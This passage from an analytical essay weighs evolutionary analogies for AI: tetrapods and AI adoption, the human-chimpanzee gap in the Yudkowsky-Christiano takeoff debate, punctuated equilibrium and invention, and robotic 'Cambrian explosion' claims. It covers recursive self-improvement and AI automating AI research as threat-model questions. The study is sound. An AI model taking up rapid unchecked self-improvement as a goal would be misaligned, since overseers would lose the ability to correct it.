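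This objection defeats the rule as a slogan, but not every use of it. Romer could have found that later amphibians had better limbs, and Kottak could have found no difference in returns. Anyone who applies the rule to AI should also test it in a way that could prove it wrong. A hospital, for example, would write down today's routines (who examines the patient, who signs the notes, who approves the bill) and check in two years which are still in place.

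It also matters whose routine the technology preserves. Unlike a fish, a firm has owners and employees, and a tool that keeps the owner's business going may end an employee's job. One of the failed projects Kottak describes, an irrigation scheme in East Africa, would have had nomadic herders grow rice and pick cotton for the benefit of wealthy commercial farmers.

### Published comparisons with AI

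The comparison between early tetrapods and AI adoption circulates mainly as an informal image, and nobody seems to have published a version detailed enough to rely on. The closest published argument is in *Is AI the next Dumbwaiter?* (Rushkoff, July 2025), an essay that doesn't mention fish. Rushkoff claims that the companies racing to build AI look revolutionary but mainly want to protect the monopolies they already have. The title refers to the small food elevator at Monticello, Thomas Jefferson's house. According to Rushkoff, it was meant to keep dinner guests from seeing enslaved people, rather than to save those people from climbing the stairs.

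Rushkoff and Romer both describe new equipment that serves an old way of life. For Romer, limbs that helped animals stay in the water eventually made life on land possible, but Rushkoff thinks that using AI to defend existing businesses will prevent deeper change unless people deliberately choose otherwise. Rushkoff's essay is a polemic and offers no data on how companies use AI. One of his examples also fits Romer's rule badly because the new uses came first. He recalls that early internet users experimented freely, and that older business habits took over once investors arrived.

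The analogy is therefore best treated as a thought experiment. It can be split into four claims, each with a biological side and an AI side.

| Claim | Vertebrates moving onto land | People adopting AI |
|---|---|---|
| New tools first keep old routines going | Limbs first helped animals live in water | Firms first add AI to existing jobs and procedures |
| The useful parts existed before the new use | Lungs and limb bones evolved before life on land | AI runs on equipment and data that people made for other purposes |
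| Early users perform badly in the new setting | The first tetrapods on land walked poorly | The first people to work with AI make costly mistakes |
| Whoever arrives first makes later entry harder | Established land animals may keep amphibious fish out | Early adopters or suppliers may shut out later ones |

### New tools and old routines

GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant that appeared in 2021, is an example of a new tool fitting into an existing routine. It suggested the next few lines of code inside the editor a programmer already had open, and the programmer planned, checked and submitted the work much as before.

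AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, fits the rule much less well. By the summer of 2022 DeepMind had released about 200 million predicted structures, roughly a thousand times as many as biologists had worked out by experiment. No laboratory had been working on that scale, so AlphaFold was not keeping an existing routine going. A defender of the rule could answer that biologists had always wanted protein structures, but this kind of after-the-fact fitting makes the rule suspect.

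Firms may also adopt AI defensively, to avoid losing customers to competitors that have already bought it. The encyclopedia entry *Romer's rule* likens the rule to the Red Queen effect, in which species have to keep evolving just to keep up with others that are evolving too. If many firms adopt AI for this reason, it could spread widely without making any of them more profitable.

### Parts that already existed

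Feathers evolved before flight, just as lungs and limbs evolved before life on land. The Scientist's *Revolutionary Repurposing* treats this reuse of existing traits as a general principle behind life's great revolutions.

AI has similarly relied on things made for other purposes. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto used two graphics cards designed for video games to train AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the modern boom in neural networks. Later systems learned from web pages that people had written for one another. But Google designed a chip specifically for neural networks and was using it in its data centers by 2015. Unlike natural selection, engineers who know what they need can build a missing part.

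Having the parts also doesn't determine how they will be used. Many Devonian fish had lungs, and fish have evolved some form of walking at least five times, though some walk only on the ocean floor, according to *How fish evolved to walk* (2023). Yet all land vertebrates descend from a single lineage. An observer in the Devonian could have listed many fish with promising traits but would have had no good way to tell which ones would give rise to land vertebrates. Similarly, a firm's digital records and fast connections show that it could use AI, but they are weak evidence of whether it will use AI well.

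### Bad early performance

In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had used the chatbot as if it were a search engine. That habit had worked well enough with legal databases, which return real documents, but it failed with a program that could invent plausible cases. The lawyer resembles the early tetrapods in Dickson and Pierce's study, whose upper arm bones were poorly suited to walking on land.

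Other early users did well almost at once. In a 2023 working paper, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer support agents who received an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved 14 percent more problems per hour on average, and novices and less skilled agents improved by 34 percent.

The main difference between these cases is probably how much the work changed. The support agents still answered the same customers through the same chat window, and they could ignore a bad suggestion. The lawyer had a new task, checking whether each source existed, and didn't realize it. Like the lawyer, *Acanthostega* was competent in its usual setting, which was water. Early users of AI will therefore probably do worst where it changes the job. A firm that keeps its old routines may avoid the bad start but miss the gains from reorganizing.

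### The advantage of arriving first

Blennies alone have evolved an amphibious way of life seven times, according to Discover Wildlife, yet none of these fish has moved fully onto land. Competition from established land animals is only one possible reason, so the biological half of this claim is itself a hypothesis.

Moving early on AI seems to give a more lasting advantage to companies that supply the technology than to companies that use it. Nvidia released CUDA, its software for programming graphics chips, in 2007. Researchers wrote their AI programs with it, and rival chipmakers have since had to persuade them to switch. Jasper, an early adopter, sold a writing assistant built on OpenAI's models, and investors valued it at $1.5 billion in October 2022. The next month, ChatGPT offered the public much the same ability for free, and by the following summer Jasper was laying off staff.

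Rushkoff gives a reason to expect more cases like Jasper's. Businesses that hand their skills over to AI buy from the same few technology companies as their competitors, so they become harder to tell apart. AI by itself won't give an early adopter an advantage, but the adopter can still gain one from something its rivals can't buy, such as its own data or a well-trained staff.

### Where the comparison breaks down

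No fish chose to leave the water or foresaw what would follow, although Lull wrote of ambition. Managers can plan to reorganize from the start, so they don't have to go through a stage in which AI helps preserve the old routine. This difference weakens the claim about old routines, but perhaps less than it seems to, because the planners of Kottak's 68 projects also had foresight, and about half of what they planned still clashed with the local culture.

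Natural selection acts over generations, whereas a firm can copy a competitor's method within months. Neither a bad start nor an early lead has to last, which undercuts two of the claims. The bichirs that Standen and colleagues raised on land are a slightly better model for a firm than the fossils, since they walked better after eight months with no genetic change. But each bichir had to adjust for itself, while a firm can write down what it has learned and teach it to new employees.

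Land did not change in response to the fish, though it did become easier to live on if Romer was right about the insects. Developers do redesign AI when its users struggle, so the users don't have to do all the adapting. This should shorten the period of bad performance, but it may also help old routines survive, because an office has less reason to change if developers will change the software to suit it.

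The last difference is the most serious for people who don't adopt AI. Workers and firms without AI share their markets with those that have it, whereas the animals that moved onto land left the water to the fish. Fish that stayed in the water flourished and still make up about half of all vertebrate species, so the analogy would lead us to expect that staying behind is safe. It was not safe in Java, a case Kottak cites, where the richest farmers were the main adopters of new rice-growing techniques in the 1970s. Harvesting machines replaced hired villagers, and the owners began farming land that they had previously let to sharecroppers. The poorest villagers had adopted nothing but lost their work and tenancies anyway, and most of those who left for the cities joined the unemployed.

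### The claims that survive, and the question of speed

The claim about existing parts is the best supported but the least informative, because a useful part is much easier to recognize afterwards than in advance. It is reasonable to expect established organizations to start by fitting AI into their old routines, though the evidence for this comes more from Kottak's farmers than from the fossils, and AlphaFold shows that some users will do something new straight away. Early performance is likely to be bad where AI changes the job, but it need not stay bad. The claim that whoever arrives first makes later entry harder does not hold as a general rule about adopters, though it may still hold for some suppliers.

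None of this helps predict how fast AI will spread. Estimates of how long the move onto land took range from 6 million to 76 million years. Counting generations instead of years doesn't help. If an early tetrapod generation lasted three years and a firm revises its methods every three months, then 6 million years is two million generations, and the firm would need 500,000 years to make that many revisions. Using the 76-million-year estimate, it would need more than six million years.

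Both answers are absurd because there is no reason to equate one round of revisions in a firm with one generation of animals. Paleontologists also disagree about what set the pace. Only one lineage of fish completed the move onto land, so there are no other cases to average it with. Dividing 6 million years by 600,000, or 76 million by 7.6 million, gives ten years for AI's transition, but a forecaster would have to know the answer already to choose the divisor.

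## Does the rise of human intelligence show that AI will leap ahead?

Early tetrapods give no reason to expect a sudden change from AI. People who do expect one more often cite the rise of human intelligence. Their argument concerns takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and it runs as follows:

1. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor about seven million years ago, and their brains still have much the same layout.
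2. Humans came to dominate the planet, and chimpanzees did not.
3. A small change to a mind can therefore produce a vast change in power.
4. Developers keep changing AI systems, so one of their changes may make AI vastly more powerful all at once.

The first two steps are facts, but the third depends on what counts as a small change. A human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Seven million years is brief in the history of life, yet it leaves time for many separate adaptations. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander calculates that if the 500 million years since the Cambrian correspond to the history of AI since 1955, then seven million years correspond to about one year. He calls the comparison forced, and like any attempt to scale down the timeline of the fish fossils, it depends on an arbitrary scaling factor.

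### Yudkowsky's version

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this argument in 2008 while debating the economist Robin Hanson. His *Surprised by Brains* is an imaginary dialogue between two observers who have watched the universe but never seen intelligence. One, a skeptic, notes that chimpanzees share 95 percent of their genome with early humans and concludes that chimpanzees will be 95 percent as good at trading ideas. The skeptic is badly wrong, so a mind with nearly all the same parts need not have nearly the same effects. When a reader asked how this was not a surface analogy, Yudkowsky agreed that it was one and that it proved nothing.

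Nine days later, in *Hard Takeoff*, he wrote that the gap between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests" a threshold in general intelligence, as when adding the last gear makes a machine far more powerful. But he added that the gap could be the sum of many changes, and that none of this evidence might apply to minds that programmers build. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, from the same debate, favors the explanation that many changes added up. It suggests that understanding other individuals may have led to better self-understanding, then to language, then to politics, which rewarded still more cleverness. If that is right, the third step of the argument is weaker than it looks, because no single small change made the difference.

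Yudkowsky relied more on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the methods that produce AI. If ability *y* grows at a constant rate *m*, then *y* = *mt* and growth is linear. If the rate of growth is proportional to ability itself, then d*y*/d*t* = *my* and growth is exponential. He argued that such a loop should either fizzle out or explode, and that a gentle takeoff would require improbably well-balanced diminishing returns. A reader correctly objected that *m* can take any value, so no line separates slow growth from fast. With *m* at 0.03 a year, ability doubles every 23 years, and with *m* at 3 it doubles every 12 weeks. We can therefore infer little about speed from the existence of a loop without measuring its strength.

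He expected the leap to come when AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook. We can now compare this prediction with events.

Hanson replied that useful changes to the brain could not pass from early humans to chimpanzees, because the two were separate species. Among people, however, innovations spread by imitation and conversation, which limits the lead of whoever has them first. He asked what would stop innovations in AI from spreading in the same way. Yudkowsky answered that AI systems might share better mental machinery with one another, but humans could not install it in their own brains. The exchange is about who would get ahead and does not settle how abruptly AI as a whole might improve.

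### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, gave the best-known reply in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or passing on culture. Those abilities overlap only partly with what helps a chimpanzee leave descendants. Simple changes could therefore have made chimpanzees much better at technology without evolution favoring those changes. Once evolution began to favor such abilities, they could improve very quickly.

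Developers, on the other hand, want their systems to be useful at every stage. If a simple change would make a system ten times more useful, somebody will probably make it as soon as possible, so large gains should not go unused for long. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs excellent products for years but has no sales department, which few real companies would do. When it finally sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight.

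Christiano also proposed a test, predicting that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of 19 percent a year, whereas at today's pace doubling takes about 25 years. Even his "slow" takeoff would be faster than any growth in the history of the world economy. Alexander reports that Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

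Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this question in a long online chat. Yudkowsky conceded that progress should look somewhat different when people aim for general ability. But he pointed out that evolution selected humans for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, not for building nuclear plants, and the same brains could still design reactors. So a modest addition to a chimpanzee-like brain can extend its abilities to a huge range of new tasks. Such an addition is possible whether or not anyone is aiming for it, and AI developers might come across one too.

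He also denied that a design with 95 percent of the technology should have even 10 percent of the impact, and asked where to find the cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin with nearly all its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. His clearest example was a nuclear chain reaction, where a tiny, smooth change in the material can determine whether the reaction dies away or grows. Each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every 1,000 neutrons lead to 999 new ones, the number of neutrons falls by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 generations. If they lead to 1,001, it rises by about the same factor.

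The example shows that a threshold is possible, but gives no reason to think that intelligence has one. To argue that it does, Yudkowsky returned to the difference between humans and chimpanzees, which Christiano explains differently. Christiano's reply weakens the inference from a leap in human intelligence to a leap in AI, but doesn't show that AI will improve smoothly. He expected smooth improvement for other reasons, mainly that somebody usually makes a slightly worse version of an invention first.

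### Did evolution miss something easy?

An early critique, *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, objects that evolution moves in small steps. If those steps led to an enormous gain, some small changes to a mind must have enormous effects, and developers who look for the steepest improvement might be more likely than evolution to find them. The essay adds that developers also select for substitutes, such as scores on narrow tests, because nobody can measure general intelligence directly. A commenter replied that evolution began selecting for intelligence late, and that progress from then on could have been continuous, and fast only by evolutionary standards. Both conclude that the human case provides little evidence about AI, though the essay still counts it as weak evidence for sudden change.

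Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, responded to Christiano in 2020 by splitting his reply into two claims. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for cultural ability all along. The second is that developers will keep pursuing whatever makes AI more capable. Ngo gave the first claim a 50 percent chance of being true and the second 30 percent. If the claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 15 percent, and one reader asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff. Ngo was unsure that he was arguing about the right thing. His caution seems reasonable, because even if Christiano's reply fails, someone still has to show that what happened to apes will happen to AI.

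The claim about evolution depends on why chimpanzees lack a culture like ours. Ngo gave a 45 percent probability to an explanation that supports Christiano's view, which is that culture would have helped chimpanzees, but evolution had trouble selecting for it because it requires several individuals. A talented speaker gains nothing if nobody can understand. He gave 40 percent to the possibility that culture is of little use until other abilities are nearly human. If learners copy a skill correctly 90 percent of the time, the first failure to pass it on comes, on average, at the tenth attempt. At 95 percent accuracy it comes at the 20th, and at 99 percent at the 100th. A small improvement in copying can therefore make a skill last much longer. Ngo gave the remaining 15 percent to the idea that cultural skills are complex and take a long time to evolve.

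On the claim about developers, Ngo pointed out that researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized an early version of them in *Perceptrons* (1969). A more recent oversight also supports Ngo. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Takeshi Kojima and colleagues raised the share of arithmetic problems that a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, could solve from 18 percent to 79 percent by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step." GPT-3 had been out for two years by then. But the gain was on one kind of test, and anyone with access to the model could use the trick the same day. Developers do miss easy gains, but a gain would have to be much larger to repeat the rise of human intelligence.

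### Culture instead of cleverness

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years but began farming only about 12,000 years ago. For about 96 percent of our history, people with brains much like ours lived by hunting and gathering. If better brains had been enough for humans to become as dominant as they are today, that should have happened much sooner.

*Refining the Evolutionary Analogy to AI* (Berglund, 2020) explains the delay by a change in how our ancestors improved. Biological evolution improved them through their genes, and then cultural evolution improved them far faster by letting people keep and add to what earlier generations had learned. On this account, AI should leap ahead only if the way it improves also changes. Berglund suggests two candidates for such a change: AI that rewrites its own code, and AI systems that coordinate with one another at high speed.

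Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, goes further and calls the difference between us and chimpanzees "a zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated." Humans already have symbolic language and a culture that accumulates, so AI can't be the first to acquire them. Language models fit this point, since they learn from human-written text and so start with much of our culture. But the conclusion is too strong, because a different change in the way knowledge grows could still have effects as large.

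In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope quantified the cultural explanation. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Pope supposed that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. If culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of that learning, it still moves more than 100,000 times as fast as evolution. On this view, our ancestors leapt ahead because culture began to save some of the immense amount of learning that had been lost with each generation.

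AI developers don't waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computing power into training a few large models, not into millions of small ones that they then delete. Pope concluded that the human leap is no evidence for a similar leap in AI. He thought a fast takeoff was possible for other reasons, especially if AI took over AI research, but expected it to be less abrupt than the human leap.

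The figure of 100,000 is unreliable because it counts one adjustment in a brain as equal to one generation of natural selection, and nobody knows whether the two are comparable. But Pope's argument only requires the ratio to be enormous, and it probably was.

Jan Kulveit, who also works on AI safety, disputed the biology. Animals do pass on some of what they learn, through imitation and teaching. In two regions of a monkey's cortex, about 10 percent of the neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees the same action, which may help it learn by imitation. If other animals could already learn from each other and the benefits were so large, it is odd that no other species gained them. Perhaps our ancestors chanced on something more specific, such as a first set of symbols that made further symbols possible. A chance discovery like that would make sudden change in AI easier to imagine.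 Another commenter replied that imitation without symbolic language can't pass on general knowledge about the world, however many neurons an animal devotes to it.

Kulveit's objection doesn't refute the cultural explanation, but it does undermine Pope's certainty about it. Nobody knows exactly what started cumulative culture, so we can't rule out something similar in AI development. That uncertainty is a reason to keep the possibility open, but a poor reason to consider it likely.

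### What AI has done since the debate

Events have partly tested the forecasts in the 2021 exchange. OpenAI had just released Codex, the model behind GitHub Copilot. Christiano called Codex almost useless, and expected such tools to improve step by step until they greatly sped up programming. He guessed that revenue would start below $10 million a year and double annually, which gives less than $160 million by 2025. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that its coding tool, Claude Code, was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, six months after its general release. Christiano was right that weaker versions would be useful first, but his revenue estimate was far too low. He also wrongly expected competitors to erode the markup on Nvidia's chips; Nvidia's gross margin rose from about 65 percent to 75 percent over the next three years.

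Yudkowsky committed to less, saying he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved sharply within two years and programmers adopted it everywhere. Christiano complained that someone whose view is compatible with every result shouldn't take credit for predicting any of them.

AI scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, are a recent example of a jump. When the test launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that humans could solve all of the puzzle environments and that the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, from the same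 month, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup.

Steady improvement can produce a rise like the one on ARC-AGI-3, from almost nothing to most of the test in eight months, even though it looks like the leap from chimpanzee to human. If a puzzle takes 50 steps, all of which must be right, a system that makes a mistake on 10 percent of steps will solve it 0.5 percent of the time. If its error rate falls to 0.7 percent, it will solve the puzzle 70 percent of the time. Halving the error rate every two months would produce that improvement in eight months. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't work exactly like this, but the example shows why a sudden rise in a score is weak evidence of a sudden rise in ability. In addition, a score measures capability, whereas the argument from chimpanzees concerns power over the world.

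AI research offers better evidence, because both men expected it to matter most. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models. Christiano had predicted that AI would take over AI research gradually, well before anything catastrophic. Yudkowsky thought it would be unsurprising if a powerful prototype appeared before earlier versions had automated much research. On this point events have favored Christiano, though a rise this large in six months is very fast for a gradual change.

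*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested whether AI can decide which experiments to run. Models and human experts were given eight open-ended AI research tasks, and a fixed coding agent ran the models' experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of the 24 experts did on each task. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that trend is right, models were still well behind those experts at the start of 2026.

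*Hard Takeoff* predicted a leap when AI could do AI theory as researchers do, and the trend is relevant to that prediction because choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them are a large part of that work. AI passed the experts on these tasks, and the reported trend is a steady doubling, with no explosion when AI overtook them. Christiano had expected AI to take about a year, not weeks, to become twice as impactful once it matched people. The doubling time of three months falls between the two, though efficiency on eight tasks is only a rough stand-in for impact. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that doing well on set tasks is not the same as overhauling AI theory, and that AI has not yet reached the threshold he described.

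### Is AI research a new way of accumulating knowledge?

In the cultural account, humans leapt ahead because they began to save knowledge that had previously been lost. But AI researchers already record their results in papers and code, and an AI that designs the next experiment adds to that stock. In this respect, using AI for research is more like adding many researchers than like acquiring language for the first time.

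AI research also differs from culture in that it improves the thing that does the learning, whereas culture gave people better knowledge but left their brains almost unchanged. A developer can also copy what one model has learned into thousands of others without teaching each of them. If AI came to do AI research largely by itself, that would be the kind of change Berglund had in mind. In 2026 the change is incomplete. People still supervise the research, and in August Claude led only about a quarter of it at Anthropic.

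The remaining human work also limits how much AI can speed up research. If research tasks follow one another and AI does 26 percent of the work instantly, the whole process becomes only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to do half of the work instantly. This simple model leaves out research that nobody would have attempted without AI, so the true gain could be larger. Still, even if AI's share of the work grows rapidly, the effects can be modest at first and become much larger as the human share shrinks.

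Christiano thought that AI would overtake people as a source of progress when it was roughly as fast as they were. He compared this with culture, which he thought must have overtaken biological evolution when the two were equally fast. Yudkowsky asked when in prehistory that had happened. Nobody can answer, but the comparison suggests that even a large speedup from AI would start from a much faster base than culture did. Culture took over from a process that needed hundreds of thousands of years to produce a complex adaptation, while AI is taking over from human researchers, who were already improving their systems from one year to the next.

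Christiano predicted fast but continuous progress, which can end almost as abruptly as anything Yudkowsky described. The two discussed a sequence in which progress takes 12 months to double, then 6, then 3. Each step follows smoothly from the last, but the times add up to at most 24 months, however many doublings there are. In practice, shortages of chips, electricity or experimental results would interrupt the sequence. Yudkowsky accepted that some part of any process is always continuous, so smooth progress up to 2026 doesn't refute him. His view would gain real support if a series like the one in *TasteVal* went from doubling every three months to doubling every few days while the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed about the same.

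## Does technology change in bursts, as species seem to?

The debate about takeoff is about a single great leap. People who expect technology to advance through many smaller leaps often cite punctuated equilibrium, the theory that species mostly stay stable and change in short bursts when new species form. Popular versions shorten this to "long calm, then upheaval" and leave out the formation of new species, which is the most helpful part for understanding AI.

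### What Eldredge and Gould proposed

Charles Darwin expected fossils to show one species turning into another by tiny steps, and he blamed the shortage of such series on gaps in the fossil record. In 1972 the paleontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould, in *Punctuated Equilibria*, argued that many of these gaps reflect how species evolve. They started from the standard account of how living species form, in which a small population becomes isolated at the edge of its species' range and adapts to local conditions until it no longer breeds with the parent species. Because the population is small and changes quickly by geological standards, paleontologists will rarely find fossils of it. If the new species later spreads into its ancestor's territory, it appears suddenly in the rocks there.

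This account makes predictions that "long calm, then upheaval" does not. A new species should differ most from its parent when it first appears, instead of drifting away from it afterwards. Fossils of one species should vary more from place to place than from layer to layer. The parent species may also survive alongside the new one, so a burst need not eliminate what came before. One test case was the Jurassic oyster *Gryphaea*, whose shell supposedly coiled more tightly over time. Anthony Hallam found that it appeared abruptly and then showed no such trend, and he concluded that it had evolved quickly elsewhere and moved into the area.

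Even the title of Eldredge and Gould's third draft, *Speciation and Punctuated Equilibria* (1972), put speciation first. Popular use of the term also confuses how fast evolution goes with how it proceeds. Brandeis University's *All you need to know about Punctuated Equilibrium (almost)* explains the difference. If a species takes 50,000 years to form and then lasts five million, its formation takes up 1 percent of its history and looks instantaneous in the fossil record, yet each generation differs only slightly from its parents.

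In 1972 Eldredge and Gould admitted that there was little hard evidence for either view, and that theirs was as much a preconceived picture as the one they criticized. In 2007 the paleontologist Gene Hunt analyzed more than 250 series of measurements from fossil lineages and found steady change in one direction in only about 5 percent. The rest were split about equally between stability and random wandering.

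### Mokyr's two kinds of invention

The economic historian Joel Mokyr applied the theory to invention in 1990, in the article *Punctuated equilibria and technological progress* and the book *The Lever of Riches*. He distinguished macroinventions, radical breaks with no clear ancestor, from microinventions, small improvements to existing techniques. Theories About Engineering's *Technology Creativity as the Lever of Economic Progress*, a summary of the book, lists the windmill, spectacles and the mechanical clock among his medieval macroinventions, and gas lighting and the Jacquard loom among those of the late eighteenth century. A macroinvention gives people something new to improve. The improvements gradually become harder to find, and progress slows until the next macroinvention. People make microinventions in response to costs and demand, but macroinventions depend more on luck and individual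 talent, so their timing is hard to explain.

Mokyr also explained why the early bursts died out, and he shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for this work. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Sustained economic growth through technological progress* (2025), people before the Industrial Revolution mostly didn't know why their techniques worked. They therefore couldn't tell promising improvements from hopeless ones, and an investor might back a perpetual motion machine. In *Science, Technology, and Knowledge* (1998), Mokyr gives the example of farmers who sowed clover because it made the next crop grow better, without knowing that it added nitrogen to the soil. Once science and practical work began to inform each other, improvements no longer ran out so quickly.

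In Mokyr's explanation, the long calms had a cause that people later removed, so a calm need not follow every burst. His explanation doesn't clearly predict whether improvements in AI will run out, because developers know that larger models trained on more data make fewer errors, and by roughly how much, but understand much less about how a trained model produces its answers.

Mokyr's use of biology is loose. An invention with no ancestor resembles evolution in a single jump, an idea that most biologists abandoned in the 1930s and that Eldredge and Gould did not revive. Mokyr borrowed the pattern of bursts from their theory but not its mechanism. By 1998 he was himself listing differences between technology and biology. People can revive an abandoned technique from a book, for example, but not an extinct species. Some doctors facing drug-resistant malaria went back to quinine. In *Culture,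 Growth, and Economic Thought* (2017), he called his earlier ventures with the analogy "reckless" and warned that it might mislead as much as it enlightened. He added that evolutionary theory is a poor guide to the future because so much depends on chance.

Smooth economic growth is no evidence against bursts, though. Field (1994), in *French Optical Telegraphy, 1793-1855*, points out that steady growth in the whole economy can hide abrupt changes within industries. Suppose 100 equal industries each double their output overnight once a century, one industry a year, and don't otherwise grow. Total output would show no bursts. It would grow by 1 percent in the first year, and the growth rate would fall slowly to about half a percent in the last.

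### Levinthal and the case of wireless

The management scholar Daniel Levinthal made more use of the biology. In *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change* (1998), he argues that the critical event is usually speciation, the application of an existing technology to a new use, rather than a transformation of the technology itself. The new users judge the technology by different standards and may have more money to spend, so it develops in a new direction and often faster. His main example is wireless communication.

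In 1887 the physicist Heinrich Hertz sent and detected radio waves in his laboratory. To test James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, he only needed to detect a spark's effect across a room. Guglielmo Marconi wanted to send messages, so he needed range. He used a similar spark transmitter with a more sensitive detector and better aerials, and in 1896 he received a message over two miles, according to Maclauren's *Invention and Innovation in the Radio Industry*. His best customers were ships, which no cable could reach. After ships answering the *Titanic*'s distress signals rescued 711 people in 1912, maritime authorities required every seagoing vessel to have a wireless operator on duty around the clock, as Discover magazine recounts.

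Sending speech by radio was harder than sending Morse code, because a spark transmitter emits waves in short pulses, which can carry dots and dashes but not a voice. Engineers needed a continuous wave for speech. The triode, a vacuum tube that Lee De Forest applied to patent in 1907, could eventually produce such a wave and amplify a faint signal, but early triodes did neither well. Much of the improvement came from the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), which wanted amplifiers for its long-distance telephone lines. In 1915 AT&T sent speech by radio from Virginia to the Eiffel Tower.

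Regular broadcasting began in 1920 and needed the least new technology. Anyone with a receiver could listen in on a radio signal, which was a defect for customers who wanted to send private messages but the whole point of broadcasting. Marconi had taken radio to market but "never had the idea of broadcasting", the historian Susan Douglas told Discover. By 1920, Hertz's experiment was 33 years old and De Forest's patent application was 13, though to most of the public radio must have seemed to come from nowhere in the 1920s.

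In the history of wireless, Levinthal's argument fits broadcasting better than telephony, which had to wait for a real advance in equipment. Even that advance partly supports him, since engineers improved the triode for one use and then moved it to another. The analogy with biology also fits better here than in Mokyr's version, because new uses began at the edge of an existing market and the parent form survived, with ships still sending Morse code in the 1990s. But a new species forms when it stops interbreeding with the old one, and the uses of wireless were not isolated in this way. Engineers put vacuum tubes into telegraph receivers and telephone lines as well as broadcasting stations. An advance made for one use can therefore speed up all the others, which is a reason to expect technologies to change faster than species do.

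### A Cambrian explosion for robots?

The Cambrian explosion was a period more than 500 million years ago in which large animals of many kinds appeared in the fossil record. One hypothesis attributes it to vision. Once some animals could see their prey, others needed armor, speed or eyes of their own, and each adaptation put pressure on other animals to adapt.

In a 2015 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Gill Pratt, a former manager of robotics programs at DARPA, the US military's research agency, suggested that robotics might be close to its own Cambrian explosion. Hsu explains in *What a Robot 'Cambrian Explosion' Means* that the trigger would be a combination of deep learning, which lets robots generalize from experience, and "cloud robotics", which lets them share it over a network. If 1,000 robots each practice for an hour and pool the results, each can draw on 1,000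 hours of practice. Once growth in robots' abilities began in earnest, it "will likely be explosive", according to the summary of Pratt's article in Siegel (2015), *Gill Pratt*, though Pratt said the timing was hard to predict.

Shared learning has improved robots' performance. In 2023 the Open X-Embodiment project pooled data from 22 types of robot. A model trained on this data succeeded about 50 percent more often, on average, than methods that individual laboratories had developed for their own machines. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) reports that by March 2026 people had connected OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to humanoid robots, and that another set of software tools let robots receive reusable skills.

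These examples show that robots can share skills, but not that robotics has exploded. Waymo's driverless taxis are a better commercial test because they all run the same driving software. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and was operating in five American metropolitan areas by the end of 2025. The service has spread steadily, slowed by the need to test the cars and get permission in each new place. This doesn't refute Pratt, since he gave no date for an explosion.

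A more basic weakness of the comparison is that the Cambrian explosion was an increase in variety, while robots that share what they learn tend to become more alike. If vision drove the explosion, it did so through conflict between animals, and a trilobite could not pass on what it had seen to the rest of its species. Sharing may let robots improve much faster than animals did. Pratt's argument about pooled experience is a good one, but it doesn't depend on the comparison with the Cambrian explosion.

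### Are the early branches the ones to steer?

*Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a November 2023 opinion piece in Scientific American, draws a different lesson from the Cambrian. Many early animals died out without descendants, while the survivors founded the major animal groups alive today. What happened then determined much of what came later, and perhaps it could have gone differently. The essay argues that if AI is like that, people have the most influence over it now.

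Biologists have long disagreed about whether evolution could have gone differently. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Gould argued that luck decided which Cambrian animals survived, and that replaying the history of life would give a different result. Simon Conway Morris, who had studied the same fossils, replied that evolution repeatedly produces the same solutions. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, evolved camera-like eyes independently.

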